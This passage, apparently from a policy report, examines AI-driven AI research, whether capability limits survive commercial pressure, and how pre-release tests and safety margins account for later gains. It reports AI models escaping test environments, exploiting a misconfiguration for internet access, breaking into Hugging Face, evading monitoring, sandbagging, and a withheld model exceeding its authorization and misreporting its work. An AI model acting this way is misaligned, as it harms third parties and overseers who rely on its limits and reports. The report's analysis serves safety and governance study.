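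These results fit together if agents do well at research when they have a score to measure their progress. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves what would count as an answer. Anthropic has also tested this kind of judgement. At 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model in November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often correct a researcher's mistake, but it isn't yet a good replacement for a researcher who is doing well.

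*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the existing evidence is too weak to forecast how AI's role in building AI will develop, and that almost all the inside information comes from what companies choose to release. Companies have reasons to impress investors as well as to inform the public, so admissions that weaken a company's own claims, such as how often people have to intervene, deserve more trust than the headline percentages.

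### Whether the process sustains itself

If a better model speeds up research, its successor should arrive sooner and speed up research even more. This need not lead to runaway growth, because each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. A simplified version of their condition is

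$$r \times u \times c > 1.$$

Here $r$ measures how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled per year. The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model gains $c$ points, estimated at 6.5, when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Each extra point increases research effort by a proportion $u$, so the condition holds if $u$ is more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

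To estimate the real value of $u$, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model gave researchers no benefit and that the newer one made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff believed of Mythos Preview. That gives

$$u = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09,$$

or about 9% per point. The whole product is then 0.56, so better models help to produce the next ones, but not enough to keep progress accelerating by themselves. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a productivity gain of roughly ten times.

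The calculation is very rough. The fourfold gain is probably too high, in which case the feedback is even weaker. But the calculation uses an average since early 2025, and the feedback could have been much stronger in recent months. Cunningham and colleagues think the value is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

From August to October 2026, the independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic's internal data, tested unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to a summary on the website Globaia. The summary gives a headline figure of about double the pace of progress. That would be a large effect at one company, but the pace could double without the process becoming self-sustaining.

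Several things could limit this feedback. Research needs experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If agents had ideas faster than the company could run experiments, the extra ideas would mostly wait to be tested. AI may also improve only some parts of the process, in which case the other parts would limit the total gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls. They expect the biggest boosts where results are easy to check.

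Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. It says most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if people always had to choose the direction, each could steer far more work than before. This is a plausible reason to expect faster progress, but steering more work doesn't overcome a shortage of chips.

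### Whether a limit passes to the next model

Suppose a developer filters virology out of a model's training data, then uses that model to help build a larger one. If the model writes training code, its ignorance of virology makes no difference, because the code will process virology papers like any other text. The larger model will learn virology unless the developer filters its training data too.

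The limit is more likely to carry over if the old model writes the new one's training data. As Drexler points out, a system can't pass on information it lacks, though the new model may be able to infer some of it. But a developer who wants a stronger model will probably add text from elsewhere, and a little may be enough to remove the limit. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood training on 300 million tokens, but even that much text could go unnoticed in a training set of several trillion.

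How well unlearning carries over may depend on how the successor is trained. If a new network learns only from the answers of a model that has unlearned a subject, it never receives the knowledge hidden in the old weights, so it may be more thoroughly limited than its teacher. If the developer instead continues training the old weights, as in *CoTrace*, the successor inherits the hidden knowledge, and unrelated training may revive it. Limits on tools and memory belong to the scaffold, so they last only if the developer builds the next scaffold with the same restrictions. A model that edits its own scaffold can't remove a block on internet access if the block is outside the files it may change.

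A successor therefore does not reliably inherit its predecessor's filter. The developer can reuse the same software but has to apply the filter to every new training set.

### Limiting research ability

A developer that wants to slow this process would have to limit the abilities used in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these from the broader abilities used elsewhere in the economy, and only the research abilities appear in their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress. A model that knows nothing about viruses, persuasion or military strategy could therefore contribute as much to its successor as one that knows about all three.

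Limiting research ability itself would be expensive, because training a model takes much the same programming skill as building other software, and that skill is a large part of what customers pay for. The ability to plan a research project may be easier to separate, and current agents are still weak at it. A developer could avoid training for it and leave planning decisions to people. But if Anthropic is right that most progress comes from routine work, this would slow progress less than it seems.

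A restriction on the released model may also not affect the people who use it most for AI research, the developer's own staff. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview before the company offered it to anyone outside. If a developer removes research skills from the public version and keeps them in its own, customers and competitors lose some help, but its own work on the next model continues unchanged. To slow that work, the developer has to limit the version its researchers use.

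The developer could leave the model unchanged and ration the computing power available to its agents. Cunningham and colleagues treat both the computing power that runs AI researchers and the computing power that runs their experiments as possible bottlenecks. A ration would be easier to measure than a gap in research judgement, and it wouldn't make the product worse at anything. The developer could also lift it just by changing a budget.

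## Whether developers keep their limits under commercial pressure

When a developer can lift a limit by changing a budget or a setting, it has a commercial reason to do so whenever the limit makes the product less useful to customers. The extra sales show up within weeks. Lifting the limit also makes an accident or misuse somewhat more likely, but the harm may never happen and would mostly fall on people other than the developer.

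Suppose a new permission for an agent would earn its developer 50 million dollars, and would add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that does 10 billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100 million dollars, twice what the permission earns. But if the developer would have to pay for only a fifth of the damage, its own expected cost is 20 million, and it profits by going ahead. In general, it profits when

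$$b > s \times \Delta p \times H,$$

where $b$ is what the permission earns, $\Delta p$ is the added chance of an accident, $H$ is the damage and $s$ is the share of it that the developer would pay.

Competition makes refusing look even worse. If a rival already offers an equally risky version, and four-fifths of the customers who want it would switch, refusing cuts the expected damage by 20 million dollars instead of 100 million, but the developer still gives up the whole 50 million. OpenAI allowed for such competition in the April 2025 version of its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The company could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and judged that the overall risk would not rise much.

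These decisions also tend to be small. Someone proposes that an assistant should read web pages, later that it should fill in forms, and later still that it should use the customer's saved logins. Reviewers compare each proposal with the product already on sale. If each of 20 steps raises the risk of a serious accident by 10%, the final risk is $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7 times the original risk. Every reviewer may have been right about the comparison they made, but to notice the total increase they would have had to compare the proposal with the original product or with a fixed ceiling.

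### From a text box to a user's browser

ChatGPT went through a sequence like this, and OpenAI announced each step:

- In November 2022, ChatGPT was a text-only service with no access to the web.
- In March 2023, OpenAI gave a small group of users plugins, which let the model browse, run code and use outside services. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code ran without internet access. OpenAI warned that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions.
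- In July 2023, it withdrew browsing because the feature sometimes displayed text that publishers had put behind a paywall. Browsing came back in September.
- In January 2025, it released Operator, an agent that clicks, types and fills in forms in a browser on OpenAI's computers. Operator handed control to the user for logins and payments.
- In May 2025, it released Codex, a programming agent that worked without internet access. Eighteen days later, users could switch that access on.
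- In July 2025, ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browsing with research tools and a virtual computer of its own.
- In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser in which the agent can work on the user's own machine, on sites where the user is already logged in.

The block on submitting forms lasted 22 months, and Codex's block on internet access lasted 18 days. OpenAI replaced both with milder controls. For example, Operator's users had to enter their own passwords, and Codex's users could choose which sites the agent could reach. A company that cared only about sales might not have added these controls, but they only check how a system uses abilities that the original blocks withheld.

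The sequence fits Branwen's prediction that AI agents will outcompete AI tools in the market, but it can't show how much of the pressure came from rivals and how much from OpenAI's own plans.

### How much freedom users grant

Users relax some limits themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it acts, but users can let it approve its own actions instead. New users choose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's study of its usage data. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the figure at over 40% by around the 750th session. Users approve 93% of permission requests, according to the same source, so the requests stop few actions.

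Some of this increase may come from wary users giving up on the agent long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group behind. Users who trust the agent can still pay attention to it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, so many of them seem to have stopped approving each step and instead watch and step in. In the longest sessions, they let it work for more than forty minutes.

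Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, users can keep giving an unchanged system more freedom for a long time without any decision by its developer. Anthropic also found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. These figures all concern programming, where users can usually undo a mistake, and people may be slower to trust an agent that sends payments.

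### Wider access to hacking skills

In 2026, developers restricted the use of their models for computer security mostly by combining refusal safeguards with a list of approved customers. OpenAI could switch off the filters around a model for an approved customer, but it had to fine-tune a separate version to reduce the refusals trained into the weights.

In February, OpenAI began a pilot programme for people who defend computer systems. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* presented the programme as a way to reduce friction for defenders while still forbidding attacks. By April, the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* describes a new model for them that refused fewer requests. In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider security programme that The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity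 Platform as a Rival to Mythos* treats as a competitor to Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

The largest change came in August, with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models carried out requests for advanced work, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. The ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 1.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the previous security model and 95.0% for the new one. OpenAI explains that security researchers had complained about persistent refusals. The figures measure how readily the models comply more than how skilled they are, and they apply only to approved customers.

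OpenAI was meanwhile preparing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed the rating, which means that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

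OpenAI at first limited the use of Astra for advanced security work to a small group that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. It planned to add more users through Daybreak once it was confident in the safeguards. Forlini also writes that the company sees sales of defensive security as a critical revenue stream.

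OpenAI widened access further in November. Selected customers first received GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research and also rated Critical. All approved customers of Daybreak's most permissive tier were due to get it within weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol to paying users. Both are rated Critical, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and Sol costs 2 dollars per million input tokens. OpenAI was now selling an everyday assistant with the same rating that had delayed a release in August, though with wider monitoring and tighter filters.

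This does not prove that OpenAI gave in to sales pressure. It had said from the start that access would grow, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend gradual release. Narrow access can also hurt defenders. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but the models refused, Forlini reports, so it turned to an open Chinese model. In The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some researchers similarly complain that limits on defenders leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Safety and revenue both favoured wider access here, so it is hard to tell which one motivated OpenAI.

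Anthropic has released one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos for approved users. A developer with this kind of arrangement can charge approved customers for capabilities the public can't get. That gives it a commercial reason to keep the public limit, but also to approve more customers.

Anthropic has also loosened its written policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties stronger safeguards to stronger capabilities, and originally included a pledge to pause if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, from February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The usual defence is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one takes the lead. That may be true, but the change makes the policy weakest in a close race, when developers have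 the most reason to hurry.

### Pauses and a shelved model

Developers also gave up time and sales in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed certain larger training runs for longer, restarted a big one on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

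OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. In a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, but they suggest that it used the delay to improve the safeguards.

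In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they succeeded through previously unknown flaws. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Anthropic had also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations that summer and paused some of its riskier training environments.

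In late September, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met its safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers at the time.

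Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips. At 4 dollars an hour per chip, a pause that left 100,000 chips idle for 11 days would cost roughly 106 million dollars. The cost could be lower, because a company can use idle chips for other work. Even 106 million dollars is a small sum for a company raising money at a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars, so losing time to competitors probably hurts it more.

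The training pauses followed accidents in which OpenAI's own models had caused trouble. This is consistent with the commercial argument, because an accident makes restraint easier to justify to investors. A danger that was uncertain and spread over many people has become a specific harm, with a known victim, that is publicly linked to the developer. If that explains the pauses, developers will tighten limits after an incident and loosen them again as people forget it.

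### Customers, courts and insurers

Some kinds of restraint help sell a product. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Cyber partly on its obedience. International Business Times reports that, without special safety instructions, it went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. This matters to customers because a firm that hires an agent to test one client's network can't let it enter anyone else's. The fault that stopped GPT-6.1 would also have put off customers, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and describes its work badly.

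Customers reward a developer for restricting what a system does without permission. They have much less reason to reward the limits that prevent misuse, which restrict what it can do when they ask.

Liability could extend the pressure to harms that customers don't feel. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If organisations like these could recover their losses in court, $s$ would rise. In the example of the 50-million-dollar permission, a developer that had to pay three-fifths of the damage would expect to lose 60 million, and would refuse the permission. Insurance could have a similar effect by replacing a possible future loss with a premium that rises with each new permission. But insurers set premiums from past losses, and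 the worst kinds of misuse have caused hardly any. A large enough disaster would also bankrupt the developer before it had paid for all the damage.

### Kept or postponed

The table shows what became of OpenAI's main restrictions between July and November 2026.

| Restriction | How it ended | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of a large training run after the July attack | Restarted on 28 August | Stricter isolation and monitoring |
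| Delay to GPT-6 Astra, announced on 7 August | Release began on 3 September | Restricted access for advanced security work |
| Pause of frontier training in September | Resumed after 11 days | No internet access during training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back in late September | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November | GPT-6.1 itself stayed unreleased |

If these measures were meant to keep a capability out of use, each only delayed it, for about two months at most. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model rated "High" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, so shelving its predecessor did not keep the product line at a lower capability level.

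But a pause for repairs ought to end once the repairs are done, so it matters who decides that they are adequate. In each case OpenAI set the requirements, ran most of the tests and judged the results. GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that the company can reach an unwelcome conclusion. Nothing in 2026 came close to the harder test of a developer keeping a profitable capability off the market for years, with no recent accident to point to, while its rivals sold it.

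### What would bind a developer

A developer can remove any technical limit it places on its own model. It has the data, chips and skill that outsiders may lack, so it can undo its own training-data filter as easily as anyone, and it can change an access list in a day. Any firmer commitment has to involve an outside party.

Law is the most obvious way to hold developers to their limits. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation. A company therefore couldn't quietly ignore its own rules, but it could still change them, even to drop a pledge to pause, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law that set the limit itself would be stricter, but legislators would have to choose a level of capability and revise it as the technology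 changed. The penalty would also have to be large enough to matter, since a million dollars is a fiftieth of what the developer would earn from the permission in the invented example.

Outside auditors can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not mention. In 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified this. An auditor in that position can warn the public, but to bind the developer it would need to check the fixes and have some power over the release. A law, or a contract with customers or insurers, could give it that power.

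An agreement among rivals would address the competitive pressure most directly, because a developer loses fewer customers by refusing a feature that nobody else sells. It would also suit a policy like Anthropic's, which ties a company's willingness to pause to its position in the race. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said pacing development would make sense, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. Each company would need a way to check what the other was training and using internally. Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing to hold back products, so a government might have to approve the agreement first. Any capable developer outside the agreement would gain the customers that its members turned away.

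## Whether tests before release can allow for later gains

Developers who claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability usually rely on tests from the weeks before release. These tests give only a lower bound on what the model can do, because a model that fails a task might succeed with different instructions, better tools or more computing time.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. A critical blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound. A developer deciding on a release does need an upper bound, but it can only estimate one by testing as hard as possible and then adding an allowance for what the tests missed and what people will invent later.

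Small shortfalls in testing compound quickly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an example with nine features of a test, such as the tools, the scaffold and the reasoning setting. If each feature brings out 95% of what the best choice would, together they bring out 63%. At 90% each, the figure is 39%. This treats the features as independent, although a good scaffold can partly make up for a poor setting. Readers often can't tell which settings researchers used. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models that the paper examined disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

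### Getting the most out of a model

Evaluators start by giving the model a good scaffold. OpenAI's rules call for the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time, to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls only for "appropriate" scaffolding and computing time, but it also takes into account the systems that people will probably build with the model. Neither rule is easy to follow, because a developer has to try several scaffolds on each new model. In Starace's experiment, the scaffold that worked best for one model made another worse.

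Companies also fall short of their own standards. In a 2024 review of its compliance with its own policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model. An employee was franker in a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that the tests had significantly underestimated the model, but that it was so far below the danger thresholds that better tests wouldn't have put it above them.

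That is a reasonable defence for a weak model, but it stops working as models get closer to the thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said such decisions were more subjective than it would like.

Evaluators also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because refusals are scored as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out almost no requests for advanced security work, so testing the released version would have shown very little about its skill. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, and may train one for this purpose. A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. If OpenAI can't overcome this, it plans to use a cautiously high estimate of the model's abilities.

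A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should fine-tune the model before testing it, since attackers will be able to do the same. OpenAI's rules require this, and the company did it with gpt-oss. The rules match the test to the access users will have, so a hosted model might be tested without fine-tuning. But a thief who stole a hosted model's weights could fine-tune them too, so a developer that isn't confident in its security has reason to fine-tune every model before testing.

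### What 36 dollars can add

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton-led study, measured how much an attacker with very little money could improve an agent. The researchers tested an open-weight programming model on puzzles from a computer security competition for high-school students. In its original scaffold, the agent solved 58% of them on a single attempt. The researchers then allowed it eight hours on one leading AI chip, which cost less than $36, without help from a human expert or a stronger model. Its score rose by more than 40% in relative terms, which works out to over 81% of the puzzles.

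Part of this gain came from trying again, because the model had one attempt when it scored 58% and several when it got the higher score. But having the model revise its own instructions after each failure worked better than repetition alone. Training it on 33 of its own successful attempts also improved its results on new puzzles.

These gains depend heavily on being able to start again after a failure. An attacker studying a copy of a program can restart as often as they like, but one trying to log in to a live system may be locked out after a few attempts. Results on school puzzles are also a poor guide to how much the same money would improve a stronger model's chances against a well-defended target.

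The study is more useful as a guide to testing. Wei and colleagues listed seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's of o3 and Anthropic's of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several allowed repeated attempts, but none let the model revise its instructions, train on its successes or redesign its scaffold. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least keep increasing the number of attempts, and of steps per attempt, until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has. At these prices, a large developer could afford to do so.

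### Leaving a safety margin

No test can include a scaffold that nobody has written yet. Developers can allow for later inventions with a safety margin, by starting protections at a lower level of capability than the one they judge dangerous.

A simple way to do this is to lower the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 rules, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and treated the threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts with a probability of

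$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

The lower pass mark therefore allows for considerable gains from elicitation. It allows less for gains from expansion, because a task the model never solves counts as a failure even if one missing tool would make it easy.

A developer can also express the margin in training compute. If a model trained with 100 units of compute would be dangerous without any enhancements, and later enhancements might improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by $m$, then protections should begin at $100/m$ units. Davidson and colleagues' typical gain of more than 5 would mean starting below 20 units, and a gain of 20 would mean starting at 5.

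To convert this into time, let $g$ be the factor by which training compute grows each year. An enhancement worth $m$ times the compute then equals

$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

years of growth. If compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 5 is worth exactly one year and a gain of 20 about 1.9 years. In other words, a model released today could, with the right enhancement, match one that developers would otherwise have taken nearly two years to train. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed growth.

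| Yearly growth in training compute | Gain of 5 | Gain of 20 | Gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold | 1.0 year | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |

The last column shows what would happen if the effects of enhancements worth 5 and 20 multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain on any one task would be smaller, but they had too few results to measure it.

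The calculation is rough for other reasons too. It assumes that an enhancement helps as much with the dangerous task as with the benchmark, and as much in a large model as in a small one, although larger models often benefit more. It also assumes that better models come only from more compute. Because algorithms improve too, this makes each gain look like more years of progress than it is. The gains of 5 and 20 come from work up to 2023, when step-by-step reasoning and web browsing were additions to a plain model. A developer whose tests already include these additions would count them twice by applying the full margin.

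### Margins in company rules

Companies have found it hard to commit to a number. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of six times the model's scale, which would cover about 1.1 years if scale grew fivefold a year. In its 2024 review, Anthropic conceded that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that existing techniques couldn't predict one with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Because that wording doesn't specify a number, it is easier to satisfy and harder for outsiders to check.

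Google sets "alert thresholds" below the capabilities it considers dangerous. These are meant to give a warning before a model can reach the dangerous level between one full assessment and the next. When a model sets off an alert, Google examines how close it is to that level, and may raise the alert threshold if it decides the model is still far off. This lets the company correct a threshold that was too low, but a company that wants to release a model could also use it to raise a threshold the model has just crossed.

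OpenAI's rules set no fixed margin below a capability threshold. Under them, work on safeguards should begin when a model appears likely to cross the threshold, even before a formal decision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while its assessment was still preliminary, as it had done in 2025 when its models became more capable in biology. This approach rightly treats doubt as a reason for more protection, but the margin it provides depends on how readily the company admits to doubt.

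Better forecasts would help developers choose a margin for later gains. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues predicted that cheap enhancements would keep improving existing models, and later results, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's on ARC-AGI-3, are consistent with this. But they did not predict how large the improvements would be, which developers need to know to set a margin. At each release, a developer could record how well it expects the model to perform a year later with the best scaffold then available, then publish how that forecast compared with the actual result. After a few releases, it would know whether its margins were too small.

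### Testing again

A hosted model's safety margin only has to cover improvements made before the next test, because its provider can add protections or withdraw the model if the result is bad. An open-weight model's margin has to cover every improvement anyone will ever make to it, because its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Testing the model again can still warn the public.

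Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. One round finished three days late because staff were improving their methods, and the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval probably produces better tests, but it also gives outsiders twice as long to improve their scaffolds before the next round.

The 2024 rules also called for a new assessment when "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, had risen more than fourfold. If each year computing power grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute quadruples in about six months, so this trigger would roughly coincide with the six-month one for new models. But better scaffolds don't change the effective compute of a finished model, so only the six-month trigger could prompt another assessment of that model.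 Since February 2026, Anthropic has built its policy around Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models.

OpenAI and Google retest models more in response to events than on set dates. OpenAI's framework requires new tests when the company makes a significant change to how people can use a model, such as by enabling fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that models now sometimes improve without a major new training run, so the company has built automated tests that it can run more often. Google fully reassesses a later version only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk.

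These triggers work well for changes the developer makes itself, but a scaffold published by an outsider is not a new version or a new feature, so it does not set them off. OpenAI commits in its rules to watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its tests as needed, and Google monitors its models after release, but neither commitment has a deadline.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to customers. Tying testing to access is sensible because the same model can do more damage as access to it widens.

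### What the law requires

Outsiders have little reason to rely on company promises alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' rules against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores measure written commitments, so actual practice could be better or worse. But phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would violate California's SB 53, which fines companies for breaking their own rules.

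The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to test a model with the kinds of tools and scaffolds that people are likely to use with it, and to include a safety margin for improvements after the assessment. The Code doesn't set the size of that margin. A framework document that METR (2025) hosts on its website also uses the term "systemic risk" and includes a commitment to "appropriate safety margins", without specifying their size.

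Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, somebody who modifies a model generally takes over its provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. For GPT-4, a third of the training compute would have cost an estimated 17 million dollars.

Hardly anyone who removes a limit would use that much compute. Fine-tuning for the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and at most about 10%. Undoing the virus filter in the largest protein model took at most about 1/80 of the threshold. Writing a scaffold takes no training compute.

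The guideline is lenient for a good reason, since a lower threshold would burden thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models for harmless purposes. But this usually leaves the original provider as the only one with a provider's duties, so its tests have to cover what other people might do to the model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models fine-tuned within a set amount of compute. Wei and colleagues note that American liability law may also require developers to consider foreseeable modifications. The improvements in their study cost 36 dollars, so it would be hard to call them unforeseeable.

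### Which routes tests can cover

Tests before release can cover existing tools and scaffolds quite well if the developer tries enough of them. The developer needs a safety margin to account for future ones.

Fine-tuning is also worth testing, and the developer has an advantage over attackers in doing so. If it filtered dangerous documents out of the training data, it may still have them and can use them to find out how much training restores the missing knowledge. A developer that seriously tries to restore that knowledge and fails has fairly strong evidence that outsiders will fail too, at least until better data or methods become public.

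Memory is harder to cover, because evaluators normally test fresh copies. They could have an agent practise for several weeks and then test it with its notes, much as Jayaram and colleagues did on AppWorld. This would show what the agent can learn about a kind of work in general, but it wouldn't cover facts that an agent collects about one particular target. Testing customers' agents with their memories intact would raise privacy problems.

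A test can measure how much a model helps with building its successor, but not what the successor will be able to do, so the successor needs its own tests. Google assumes that people trying to misuse a model may put much more effort into drawing out its abilities than its own evaluators do. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than Google into using the model for AI research, so it can look at how much its own work is speeding up. That evidence should be more reliable than a benchmark, although it comes from inside the company.

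No test can predict whether a developer will later relax a limit to win customers. A rule can require developers to run new tests before relaxing a limit, and OpenAI's rule comes close to this by covering major new features. But such a rule applies to each change separately, so a series of small permissions might never trigger it unless the developer also tested the current product against the original version, say once a year.

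## How long a limit delays a capability

Even if a developer never relaxes a limit, people usually have several other ways to get the capability, and the delay lasts only as long as the fastest one takes. If the routes take times $t_1$ to $t_n$, then

$$L = \min(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n).$$

Suppose an attacker would need four years to afford to train a suitable model and two years to steal one, but could download one in six months, when another company publishes it. The delay is six months, and perfect security against theft would not lengthen it.

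For someone who can't jailbreak a hosted model, downloading an open-weight model is probably the fastest way to get most of what the best models can do. Researchers measure the delay as the open-weight lag, which is the time between the best hosted model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

### The lag on general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best hosted ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index in early 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag, and four months was the average of these lags.

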